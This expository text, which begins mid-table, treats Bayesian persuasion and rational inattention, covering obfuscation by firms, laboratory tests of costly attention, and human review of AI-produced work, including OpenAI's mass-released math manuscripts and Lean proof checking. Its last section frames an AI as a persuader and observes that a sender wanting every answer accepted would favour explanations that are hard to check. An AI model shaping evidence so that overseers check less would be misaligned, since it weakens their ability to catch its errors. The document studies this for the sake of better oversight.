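| 0 | 100% | 0% | 30% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 6% | 33% | 0.32 |
| 1.26 | 74% | 21% | 37% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 48% | 25% | 32% | 0.04 |
| 9.8 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The firm chooses a λ of about 1.26. Missing a good product is twice as bad for the buyer as buying a bad one, so she wants to be surer before rejecting a product than before buying it. At this λ, she buys once she is 60% sure the product is good and rejects it only once she is 88% sure it is bad. Bad purchases therefore outnumber missed good ones. The judge considers her two possible mistakes equally bad, so she is equally sure whichever way she decides. Most of her verdicts are acquittals, so she wrongly acquits more defendants than she wrongly convicts, and confusion only reduces the prosecutor's convictions.

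Controlling λ is much less effective than controlling the evidence. If the firm could design the evidence, it would make a sale 90% of the time if the consumer had no other source, and 50% of the time if she could still investigate at a λ of 1.26. When it can only choose λ, it makes a sale 37% of the time. But the firm can set λ without committing to honest messages. Linhares and Monte show that, with two states and two actions, the firm does at least as well by setting λ as by sending messages without commitment. In the courtroom, setting λ leads to the conviction of 30% of defendants, while messages without commitment lead to no convictions.

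A little confusion can also be worse for the firm than either none or a lot. Suppose the consumer gains 1 from a good product and loses 2 from a bad one, and her prior is 0.7, just above her threshold of two thirds. She buys 70% of the time at λ = 0, 63% at λ = 1.26, and always once λ reaches 9.8. If her prior were exactly at the threshold, she would learn something however high λ was.

When there are several products, the best λ depends on which one the firm wants to sell. Linhares and Monte adapt an example in which exactly one of ten products is good and each is 80% as likely to be the good one as the product before it. To sell the first, the firm stops the consumer from learning, so she picks it on her prior. To sell the tenth, it lets her learn everything. To sell the third, it sets λ at about 0.55, which raises the chance that she picks it from 14% to 18%. At that λ she also considers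 the fourth and fifth products. Raising λ enough to exclude them would lead her to rely more on her prior, which favours the first two.

### Policy against obfuscation

Requiring a firm to disclose information doesn't guarantee a low λ, because the firm can fill the disclosure with useless material. A firm that is partly helpful also may not want to be fully helpful. Linhares and Monte give the example of a T-shirt seller that emails pictures and sizes to customers but doesn't offer free returns, perhaps because customers would learn too much from them. A researcher who sees the emails might mistakenly conclude that the seller would offer free returns if it could afford them, and that requiring them would be inefficient.

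Linhares and Monte also show that policymakers can sometimes make a firm fully transparent by increasing the consumer's loss from mistakes, for example by removing a replacement scheme that softens the loss from a bad product. Suppose this raises the skeptical consumer's loss from 1 to 2. Her threshold rises to one half, the firm sets λ to zero, and her payoff rises from 0.14 to 0.60. She never suffers the larger loss because she no longer buys bad products.

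Smaller changes help too. If the loss rises only to 1.5, the firm still obfuscates, but it lowers λ to about 0.46 and her payoff is 0.33. Even if the loss rose to 2 and the firm couldn't reduce λ below 0.5, she would get 0.30. The policy relies on the firm lowering λ in response. If λ stayed at 1.26, removing the scheme would leave her worse off, since she would still make mistakes and would lose more from each one.

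## Laboratory tests of costly attention

A persuader who plans around a receiver's limited attention assumes that she looks more closely when doing so is worth more to her, and that he can predict how closely she will look. Economists have tested both assumptions in the laboratory, mostly with tasks such as counting dots or adding up numbers, that anyone can get right with enough effort.

### Counting for money

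Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed subjects screens of red and blue balls and paid them according to whether their choice suited the mix of colours. In four experiments, they varied the options, the prizes and the prior odds. They inferred how attentive subjects were from how often subjects chose each option for each mix of colours.

In their 2017 draft, Dean and Neligh report that subjects paid more attention when the stakes were higher, and that the results contradict models in which choice is partly random but attention is fixed. In those models, adding a new option can't make people choose an old one more often. If attention can change, a new bet with a large prize may make it worth counting the balls, and someone who counts them may find that an old bet she used to ignore is the right choice.

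The entropy cost fit the data less well. With two equally likely states and a prize for the right answer, it predicts that the odds of being right are exp(prize/λ), so doubling the prize should square the odds. Someone who is right 75% of the time for $10 should be right 90% of the time for $20 and 96% for $30. The subjects' accuracy rose more slowly. A prosecutor who estimated λ from minor cases and used the entropy formula for serious ones would therefore overestimate how careful the judge would be. A cost that makes some states harder to tell apart than others also fit better, and the entropy cost does not allow this difference.

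### Responding and optimizing

These results show that people respond to the value of information. It is harder to test whether they respond optimally, because researchers cannot observe their cost of attention. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, devised a test that does not require knowing this cost. Suppose a subject is right 70% of the time when the prize is $10 and 65% of the time when it is $20. If she swapped the two levels of attention, her total effort would be the same and her total expected winnings would rise from $20 to $20.50, so her choices are not optimal under any cost of attention.

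Caplin and Dean found that their subjects adjusted their attention in simple cases. But passing the test in these cases doesn't prove much, because with two equally likely states and one prize for being right, a subject only needs accuracy of at least 50% that doesn't fall as the prize rises. A subject who passes is behaving optimally for some cost of attention, which may not be the cost she faces.

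Chess allows a stricter test because researchers can measure the time players spend thinking. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2024) uses millions of online moves to compare how much longer thought improves a move with the cost of having less time for later moves. Skilled players balanced the two, but weaker players spent too long on their moves. Players with less time departed further from the optimum. This is field evidence rather than a laboratory result, but it suggests that a model of optimal attention may describe an experienced judge better than a new juror.

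Another experiment gave subjects information directly and let them buy more. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* reports that the promise of more free information made subjects less willing to pay for extra information if they had seen equal numbers of blue and red balls, but more willing if they had seen two balls of one colour and none of the other.

Both responses can be sensible. Suppose each ball has a two-thirds chance of matching the true colour. After one blue and one red, one more ball gives a subject a two-thirds chance of guessing correctly. A second adds nothing because it either agrees with the first or cancels it, so she has no reason to buy a ball if a free one is coming. After two blues, one more ball can't change her guess, but if two free balls are coming, a bought ball could complete a run of three reds, which would change it. Free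 evidence from a prosecutor could similarly make a judge more or less willing to pay for her own.

### A buyer who has to do the sums

In a persuasion game, the receiver's gain from attention depends on the sender's behaviour. *Rational inattention in games*, a 2024 study by David Almog and Daniel Martin, tested whether people take this into account, with 238 subjects at the University of Hamburg. A product is worth 100 or 50 points to the buyer, with equal probability, and the seller knows which. A product worth 100 always costs 50. When the product is worth 50, the seller decides how often to charge 50 instead of the honest price of 25.

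The buyer sees the price but has to add up 20 numbers to learn the value. She has two minutes to do this and decide. If she rejects the offer, she gets 12.5 points. Each point earned in a randomly chosen round gives a one-percentage-point chance of winning €20.

The two treatments differed only in what the seller got after a rejection, either 0 or 20 points. The buyer's own payoffs were the same in both, so she had a reason to behave differently only if she expected sellers to behave differently.

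| | Seller gets 0 if rejected | Seller gets 20 if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Low-value products priced at 50 | 43.6% | 55.2% |
| Buyers' estimate of this figure | 50.8% | 61.8% |
| High-value products rejected at a price of 50 | 23.4% | 17.8% |
| Low-value products accepted at a price of 50 | 18.2% | 13.7% |

Sellers overcharged more often when rejection hurt them less. Buyers expected this, and in the second half of the experiment they made fewer mistakes of both kinds. The evidence on mistakes is weaker than the evidence on prices. Only the fall in wrongly rejected products is statistically significant on its own. For both kinds of mistake together, the difference is 4.7 percentage points after adjusting for arithmetic skill and for having a friend in the session. This difference is significant only at the 10% level once the analysis accounts for repeated choices by the same person.

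The buyers' choices also did not maximize their points. At a price of 50, accepting is worth 50 points if the product is good and nothing if it is bad, so a buyer should reject only if the chance that it is good is below 25%. Among the offers buyers rejected, 42% were good in one treatment and 29% in the other, so they would have earned more by accepting all of them.

Almog and Martin attribute this to a dislike of accepting unfair offers, which earlier bargaining experiments had also found. They assume that accepting an overpriced product feels like losing 50 points, although any value from about 21 to 290 would fit the data. With this adjustment, the buyers' choices are consistent with optimal attention. The adjustment is needed to conclude that buyers responded optimally to sellers, but not to conclude that they responded at all.

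Even with the adjustment, the entropy cost does not fit the buyers' behavior. It implies that a change in the prior should not change the beliefs at which a buyer accepts or rejects, only how often she reaches each one. As sellers overcharge more, she should therefore reject more offers, including more good ones. Buyers instead rejected fewer good products, and the chance that a rejected product was good fell from 42% to 29%. By contrast, subjects deciding alone in Dean and Neligh's experiments had largely kept to the same beliefs when the prior changed.

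The buyers' behaviour does fit models in which the cost depends on the experiment itself rather than on the change in beliefs, the kind that Denti and colleagues recommended for games. This matters for Bloedel and Segal's results because their sender chooses how often each message occurs, and these frequencies act as the receiver's prior when she reads. If a model with an entropy cost predicts people's reactions to a new prior wrongly, it may also predict their reactions to a new signal wrongly.

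### Predicting another person's attention

A sender who wants to allow for the receiver's inattention has to predict how much the receiver will learn. This is harder than the problem Almog and Martin's buyers faced, since they only had to predict a price. In *Rationally inattentive and strategically (Un)sophisticated*, Spurlino (2026) ran an online experiment with 100 people to test how well they could predict another person's learning.

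Two players decide whether to accept a deal. If both accept, one gets 90 points and the other 10. If either rejects, both get 30. The points again determine the chance of a bonus, which is $10 on top of a $10 fee. To find out whom the deal favours, each player has up to 30 seconds to judge whether a grid contains more red or more blue dots. In a practice stage, players were right 84% of the time on an easy grid of 100 dots and 61% of the time on a hard grid of 225. During the game, they always knew which type of grid their opponent had.

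An opponent with the easy grid is more dangerous because she rejects most deals that favour the other player and accepts most that favour her. A player who accepted every deal without looking would average 31 points against her, barely more than the 30 he would get by rejecting, and 38.5 against an opponent with the hard grid. A player who understood this would accept fewer deals when his opponent had the easy grid.

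Over 120 rounds without feedback, 95 of the 100 subjects reacted strongly to their own grid but barely to their opponent's. Subjects also underestimated how much an opponent with the easy grid would learn. Such opponents accepted favourable deals about 50 percentage points more often than unfavourable ones, but subjects guessed a gap of about 26 points.

Spurlino then had 40 new subjects play against computers that accepted deals at the same rates as the earlier opponents, and told the subjects those rates. These subjects did change their behaviour, mostly in the direction the theory predicts. So the earlier subjects probably had trouble predicting other people's attention, not responding to it. A prosecutor who has watched a judge decide many cases may similarly find it easier to adapt to her attention than one who has to predict it from the length of the file.

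### Senders with bad news

In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) study senders who, unlike the firm in *Strategic Obfuscation*, already know the facts when they choose how hard their report will be to understand. At a Harvard Business School laboratory, 294 subjects played 30 rounds, switching at random between the roles of sender and receiver. The sender sees a secret number from 1 to 10 and must report it truthfully, but can present it as a single number or as a sum of up to 20 numbers. The receiver has 60 seconds to guess the number and earns more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more when the guess is high. Subjects received $5 plus their earnings from every round.

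If receivers were suspicious enough, senders wouldn't gain from complexity. A sender with a 10 would report it simply, so a complex report would mean 9 or less. A sender with a 9 would then want to report simply too, and so on down to 1.

Senders usually wrote complex reports when the secret number was low and simple ones when it was high. For a 1 or 2, they used 15 or more numbers in the report over 72% of the time. For a 9 or 10, they used five or fewer over 72% of the time. Receivers guessed too high when the secret number was low, by 1.2 on average for a 1 and 0.9 for a 2. A sender with a 2 earned 71% more than he would have if every report had been simple.

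Players learned the true number after every round, and receivers made smaller mistakes as the game went on. Senders with low numbers nevertheless became more likely to choose complex reports. But those with a 1 earned about half of what they could have, mainly because they did not always make the report complex.

Only 12.6% of subjects didn't realize that complexity was a bad sign, so this doesn't explain most receivers' mistakes. On average, subjects said the number behind the most complex reports was 2.5, when it was really 3.6, so most were more suspicious than they needed to be. Yet their guesses during the game averaged 4.2 for these reports.

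Jin and colleagues think overconfidence explains more of the error. In an arithmetic test that 160 of the subjects took afterwards, 34% overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly. A receiver who quickly adds up a complex report and gets 7 should wonder whether she has made a mistake, since senders rarely hide a 7. If she trusts her arithmetic too much, she guesses 7. A statistical model that includes overconfidence fits the guesses much better than one that includes only naivety.

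An overconfident judge treats a hasty reading as a careful one, unlike a rationally inattentive judge, who makes mistakes but knows how reliable her reading is. If judges are overconfident, hard-to-read evidence can help a prosecutor even when the theory predicts that it would hurt him.

Rules that require clear language may help naive receivers. In an experiment on vague disclosure, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann found that senders used vagueness to fool these receivers. When the rules required precision, fewer senders disclosed anything, and silence misled some receivers too. On balance, requiring precision still improved communication and left naive receivers better off.

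### Who takes advantage of commitment

In Jin and colleagues' experiment, senders chose their reports after seeing the number. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested whether people can take advantage of committing to a signal beforehand in *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2022). One treatment reproduces the courtroom example with slightly different numbers. An urn holds two blue balls and one red one, and the computer draws one. The receiver wins $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender wins $2 if the receiver guesses red.

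The sender publicly chooses a rule for his messages, then sees the ball and can secretly change the rule. The computer uses the original rule anyway with a probability that both players know. This probability measures how committed he is. In some treatments he can lie about the colour, and in others he can only tell the truth or say nothing.

If the sender can't commit but can lie, the receiver learns nothing, as in the courtroom. If he can neither commit nor lie, he reveals every red ball, so silence means blue and she learns everything. With full commitment, the result should be the same whether or not he can lie. If he can lie, he says red for every red ball and half the blue ones. If he can't, he stays silent for those same balls and says blue for the rest. Either way, she guesses red two thirds of the time, and the correlation between the ball and her guess is 0.5. More commitment should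 therefore make communication more informative when lying is possible and less informative when it isn't.

Fréchette and colleagues found both effects. Receivers also gave more weight to the public rule when the sender was more likely to be bound by it. But with full commitment, senders revealed more when they could not lie than when they could, although the theory predicts no difference.

Their explanation is that some senders are "commitment blind", meaning they choose the same rule as they would without commitment. In the treatments with full commitment, such a sender tells the receiver nothing if he can lie and everything if he can't. If a fifth of senders did this and the rest played optimally, the average correlation would be 0.4 when lying is possible and 0.6 when it isn't. An aversion to lying can't explain the pattern, because it would make senders who can lie more informative than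 predicted, but with full commitment they were less informative.

Behaviour was closer to the theory in simpler tasks. Fréchette and colleagues describe an experiment by Quyen Nguyen in which senders picked a signal from a short list, and a large fraction chose the best one given how receivers behaved. Senders may therefore find it easier to recognize the best signal than to design it themselves.

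### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests the optimal signals for an inattentive receiver. In the persuasion experiments, reading the message takes no real effort. In the attention experiments, the sender chooses a price or the difficulty of a report but does not design the evidence. Spurlino names three earlier experiments on strategic attention, by Almog and Martin, by Jin and colleagues, and by Geoffroy de Clippel and Kareen Rozen. According to Jin and colleagues, senders in de Clippel and Rozen's experiment can make receivers count red and blue balls to learn the state, and most do. This experiment also tests the choice of difficulty rather than of signal. The stronger evidence of guilt in Bloedel and Segal's model, the teacher's downplayed report and Wei's ceiling on the evidence all appear untested.

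A direct test could combine the urn game with a grid of dots. The sender would commit to a rule, and the receiver would have to count the dots to read the message. The experiment could show whether receivers ignore messages sent under the rule that is best for the sender when reading takes no effort, and whether senders respond by calling fewer blue balls red.

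## Human overseers reviewing evidence supplied by AI

When an AI system writes a research report, carries out a long software task or proves a theorem, a person usually has to decide whether to accept the result. The AI supplies most of the evidence for that decision, and the person seldom has time to read all of it. As AI makes results easier to produce, checking them is likely to become a larger share of people's work. In the persuasion model, the AI is the sender and the reviewer is the receiver.

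### What the reviewer pays for

The models in earlier sections put the receiver's cost in different places, and the right one depends on how she reviews.

| What the reviewer does | What takes effort | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a long report the AI wrote | Decoding the text, including detail that doesn't affect her decision | Bloedel and Segal |
| Looks through the data behind the report | Learning about the state | Wei; Lipnowski and colleagues |
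| Samples from logs of what the AI did | Each log she reads | Pomatto and colleagues |
| Checks a claim independently | Each check, or each unit of uncertainty removed | Bizzotto and colleagues; Matysková and Montes |

With a written report, she also has to allow for detail that distracts her, as it did the online shop's customers.

An entropy cost, which depends only on how much a signal reduces uncertainty on average, mismeasures the work of reading logs. Suppose a reviewer thinks an AI agent is equally likely to be sound or to make a serious mistake in 1% of its tasks. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake from a faulty agent, she has to read 299 logs. If a faulty agent makes a mistake in only 0.1% of its tasks, she has to read 2,995. In both cases, a clean sample lowers her probability that the agent is faulty from 50% to about 5%, so both samples reduce her uncertainty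 by the same amount on average. The entropy cost would therefore be the same for both, although the second takes ten times as much reading.

The simplest independent check has a fixed cost and always gives the right answer. If a wrong decision costs the reviewer 1 and the check costs f, she checks only when the probability she assigns to the AI being right is between f and 1 − f. A reviewer who thinks the AI is 80% likely to be right will therefore accept its answer unchecked if checking costs more than 20% of what a mistake would.

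### Overreliance as a choice

People often accept an AI's answer when it is wrong, which researchers call overreliance. Many earlier experiments found that explaining the answer didn't reduce it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest that checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, checking an AI's explanation of a reading-comprehension answer takes almost as much reading as the passage itself. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people check only when they think the benefit is worth the effort.

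They tested this in five online studies with 731 participants, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the path the AI had taken. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could spot the mistake.

Without explanations, people overrelied on the AI more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the AI's path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in the smaller ones. Listing the path as written directions ("left, up, right") helped no more than giving no explanation.

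The list and the highlighted path contain the same information, so a cost based on mutual information can't explain why the path worked and the list didn't. Bloedel and Segal's result that wording doesn't matter therefore doesn't hold here, and a realistic model of a reviewer would need a higher attention cost parameter λ for the list.

In a small follow-up, Vasconcelos and colleagues turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Each faced three wrong answers, so the result is based on 45 decisions.

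Higher stakes also reduced overreliance. In the fourth study, participants earned either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right. With an AI that is wrong a fifth of the time, a perfect check is worth 0.2 cents at the lower bonus and 10 cents at the higher one. At the other studies' rate of $4 for 20 minutes, 0.2 cents pays for less than a second of checking and 10 cents pays for 30 seconds. People who cared only about money would hardly have checked at the lower bonus, and Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that other motives, which they did not study, also matter.

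The experiments support the persuasion model's predictions about the receiver but don't test its predictions about the sender, because the simulated AI had no goal and its explanations always exposed its mistakes. A sender who wanted people to accept every answer would have preferred the list of directions.

### When help makes the reviewer work harder

*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) applies rational inattention to the same relationship. In its model, a machine gives a person accurate but sometimes incomplete information that she absorbs without effort, and she then decides how much more to learn. With two options, the formula for her choices is the same as the one for the judge's conviction rate when the judge has the full facts.

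Boyacı and de Véricourt found that machine input always makes decisions more accurate but often increases people's effort, according to their business school, ESMT Berlin (2023). Boyacı and colleagues add that the extra effort arises when people are most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking.

In the courtroom example, suppose that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and that a program clears half of the innocent ones with certainty and reports nothing about anyone else. Without the program, a very busy judge, with a λ of 1.25, would acquit all 100 and read no files. The program clears 35 defendants, which raises the probability of guilt among the other 65 to 0.46 and makes their files worth reading. Her accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but she convicts about eight innocent people, whereas before she convicted nobody.

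A judge with a λ of 0.2 would have read the files even without the program, and with it she has to learn less, 0.42 nats per defendant instead of 0.57. An AI that handles the clear cases therefore saves work for a careful reviewer, although it creates more for a hurried one.

The machine in this model provides free evidence and has no interest in what the person decides, whereas a developer that publishes its AI model's results has an interest in how readers receive them.

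### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 problems, all written by an unreleased AI model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered 63% of the problems fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. Mathematicians had to decide which results to rely on, but the papers were hard to read. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by seven specialists in formal proof, calls most of the write-ups "impenetrable" but also says the release contains "astonishing and important mathematics".

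The 722 papers cost far less to produce than to read. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at $100 to $1,000. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematics social network Mathstodon, wrote that a big AI company was willing to spend $5 million to get mathematicians to read AI-generated papers. The user put this at about $7,000 per paper, or perhaps seven days of an expert's time. At seven days each, one person would need about 20 working years to read them all.

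Less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had also repaired 14 other papers by October 10, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

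About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that the three withdrawn papers had none. This is weak evidence that papers with Lean code are more reliable, because a single error led to all three withdrawals, so they count as one failure, and more than half of the papers had no code anyway.

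### How a proof checker saves reading

In Lean, the author writes the definitions, the theorem statement and every step of the proof as code. When someone compiles it, a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A wrong sign in a step that the proof relies on stops the code from compiling.

The reader no longer has to follow the proof, usually the longest part of a paper, but she still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper says it means. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post about an earlier OpenAI release, a reader of those ten results could check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages.

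Suppose a mathematician thinks a manuscript is 90% likely to be right. If reading it costs $7,000, checking is worthwhile only if relying on a false result would cost her more than $70,000. If Lean reduces the work to half a day, costing $500, she should check whenever a mistake would cost her more than $5,000.

As with the judge's expert, the possibility of a check can discipline the sender even if few readers carry one out. The code is also easier to share than a referee's opinion. Once one reader has compiled it and confirmed the statement, others can rely on that work or repeat it. But each reader may wait for somebody else to do the check. When Xena's account appeared, five weeks after the release, nobody had systematically carried out the checks it recommends.

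### What people still have to read

The statement of a theorem can be wrong even if its proof is perfect. Xena gives the example of a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers when n is at least 3. The theorem is about positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the formal statement is false and no proof of it will compile.

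A more troublesome mistake is to prove a true theorem that isn't the one in the paper. About 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open problem since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Xena considers the corollary impressive and notes that OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main result. Still, a reader who saw only that the paper has Lean code could wrongly conclude that the code verifies the proof of the conjecture.

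Checking the statement can itself take a lot of reading. Lean has a large library of standard definitions that people have checked, but advanced theorems often need new ones. The company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, and the definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines of code. Xena knows of nobody who claims to have carefully checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, since a badly worded version would probably be false.

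Somebody also has to run the code. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes the Xena blog, to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the proof only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The code could also contain a gap or an extra axiom that assumes what it is supposed to prove. A tool called Comparator, available through Lean's package index, Reservoir, guards against this. The user supplies the theorem in one file, the proof in another, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator then tests whether the second file proves that theorem using only those axioms. It can repeat the test with a second, independently written kernel, which helps because kernels can have bugs, and Lean's has had at least one.

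These checks establish whether a theorem is true, but mathematicians also want to know why it is true. Avigad and colleagues describe an earlier OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, whose Lean proof left little doubt that the solution was correct but whose written proof was mostly incomprehensible. They report a worry among mathematicians that focusing on correctness discourages understanding.

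This could happen in the same way that the juror relies on an easy piece of evidence and skips a better one. Suppose that knowing a theorem is true is worth 4 to a mathematician, understanding the proof is worth another 3, and reading the proof costs 5. Without Lean code, she reads the proof and gains 2. If Lean code lets her confirm the theorem at a cost of 0.5, she gains 3.5 and skips the proof, because reading it would add only 3 at a cost of 5. She is better off, but she doesn't learn how the proof works, and neither do the people she would have explained it to.

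### Using AI to find the mistakes

Not all papers have formal proofs, though AI is making them easier to produce. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. A simpler method is to ask an AI to look for errors. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) had AI check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, including one he had co-written, and he confirmed that the mistakes in all five were real.

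A specific mistake is much easier to confirm than to find, like the blue path in the maze experiment. The absence of a flag is harder to interpret. The five correct flags suggest false alarms are rare, but they don't show how many mistakes the AI missed. If 6% of papers have a major error and the AI finds 70% of such errors without raising false alarms, a paper with no flag still has a 1.9% chance of containing one. If the AI finds only 20%, the chance is 4.9%.

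Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger, reports that an AI looked for counterexamples to claims in 656 preprints posted before August 2026 and 137 posted in August and September.

| What the AI found | Before August | August and September |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 36% | 61% |
| A gap in the wording, though the intention was clear | 28% | 22% |
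| A minor error with a simple repair | 30% | 16% |
| A major error in a central claim | 6% | 1.5% |

Many of Gehrunger's colleagues say they now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which could explain the improvement. The fall in major errors is less certain than it looks, because 1.5% of 137 is only two papers. If an author has already fixed everything an AI could find, readers learn less from running a similar AI again, because any remaining errors are more likely to be ones that such models miss.

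### How well the persuasion model fits

Bayesian persuasion requires the sender to commit to a rule for releasing evidence. Training appears to give an AI something like this commitment. Once trained, the AI has a fixed probability of producing each possible output for a given input until the developer changes the AI or its settings, so it can't adopt a different rule after seeing which case it has.

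But the receiver in the persuasion model also knows the rule, and a reviewer can't learn it by inspecting the trained model. She can estimate it from experience if the AI has handled many similar cases and somebody has found out which answers were right. Spurlino's subjects adapted much better to other people's decisions once they knew how often those people accepted each kind of deal, and a track record could help a reviewer similarly. Nobody outside OpenAI could compile a track record for the model that wrote the manuscripts, because OpenAI had not released the model.

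The developer may also choose which outputs to publish after seeing them, in which case the relevant rule includes the developer's choices as well as the model's. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI's earlier release of ten results did not include the number of problems the model had failed to solve. In October the company disclosed how many problems it had tried, about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

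The number of attempts matters a great deal to a reader who can't check the proofs. Suppose the model correctly solved 335 problems, and 1% of its failures looked convincing enough to publish. With 4,000 attempts, about 37 of the 372 published results (10%) would be wrong. With 700 attempts and the same 335 solutions, only about four (1%) would be wrong. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for convincing failures, so readers can't calculate the actual error rate.

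Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, objected that outsiders knew nothing about the procedure or the failure rate. The number of attempts gives some information about the failure rate. As for the procedure, Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

If a result has a complete Lean proof of the right statement, the theorem is true no matter how many other problems the model failed on. Kamenica and Gentzkow's argument for relaxing commitment requires the receiver to know the signal and to be able to verify what the sender reports. Lean provides that verification, at least for correctness, and the receiver no longer needs to know the signal to judge whether the theorem is correct.

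When a sender can prove good news, a suspicious receiver should treat silence as bad news. This inference is weak for mathematicians reading OpenAI's manuscripts without Lean code, because the missing formal proofs may just be late. OpenAI said it would add more code as it obtained it, and Xena's impression is that the company published before some of the formal proofs were finished.

A developer's reputation can partly substitute for commitment. After experts complained of research misconduct in the August release, an OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the results being correct (*OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). Withdrawing three papers within a day is consistent with that promise. Reputation works best for errors that outsiders would eventually find.

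The assumption of a shared prior fits less well, because a developer has seen how its model performed on earlier problems and the reader hasn't. Alonso and Câmara allow the sender and receiver to start with different beliefs about the state, but the two must still agree on how likely each message is in each state. A reader who has never used the developer's model has little basis for judging how often it writes a convincing proof of something false.

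Mathematical proofs are also hard to fit into a Bayesian persuasion model, because a perfect Bayesian reasoner who knew the axioms would already know whether a statement follows from them. A proof saves the reader computation but gives her no new facts about the world. A rational inattention model can still treat her as if she were learning about an unknown state, but the amount of uncertainty a proof removes is then a poor guide to how much work it takes to follow. Reviews of an AI's experiments or logs fit Bayesian persuasion better, because they concern facts that the reviewer couldn't have deduced.

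The model is most useful for predicting when a reviewer will check. Vasconcelos and colleagues found the effects of effort and stakes that the model implies, and the value of a check is easy to calculate. The model's predictions about senders have much less support. OpenAI attached computer-checkable proofs to papers that few people would have time to read, as a persuader should when attention is scarce. But the company had also consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians on how to share its results, and it may have attached the proofs without any thought of persuasion.
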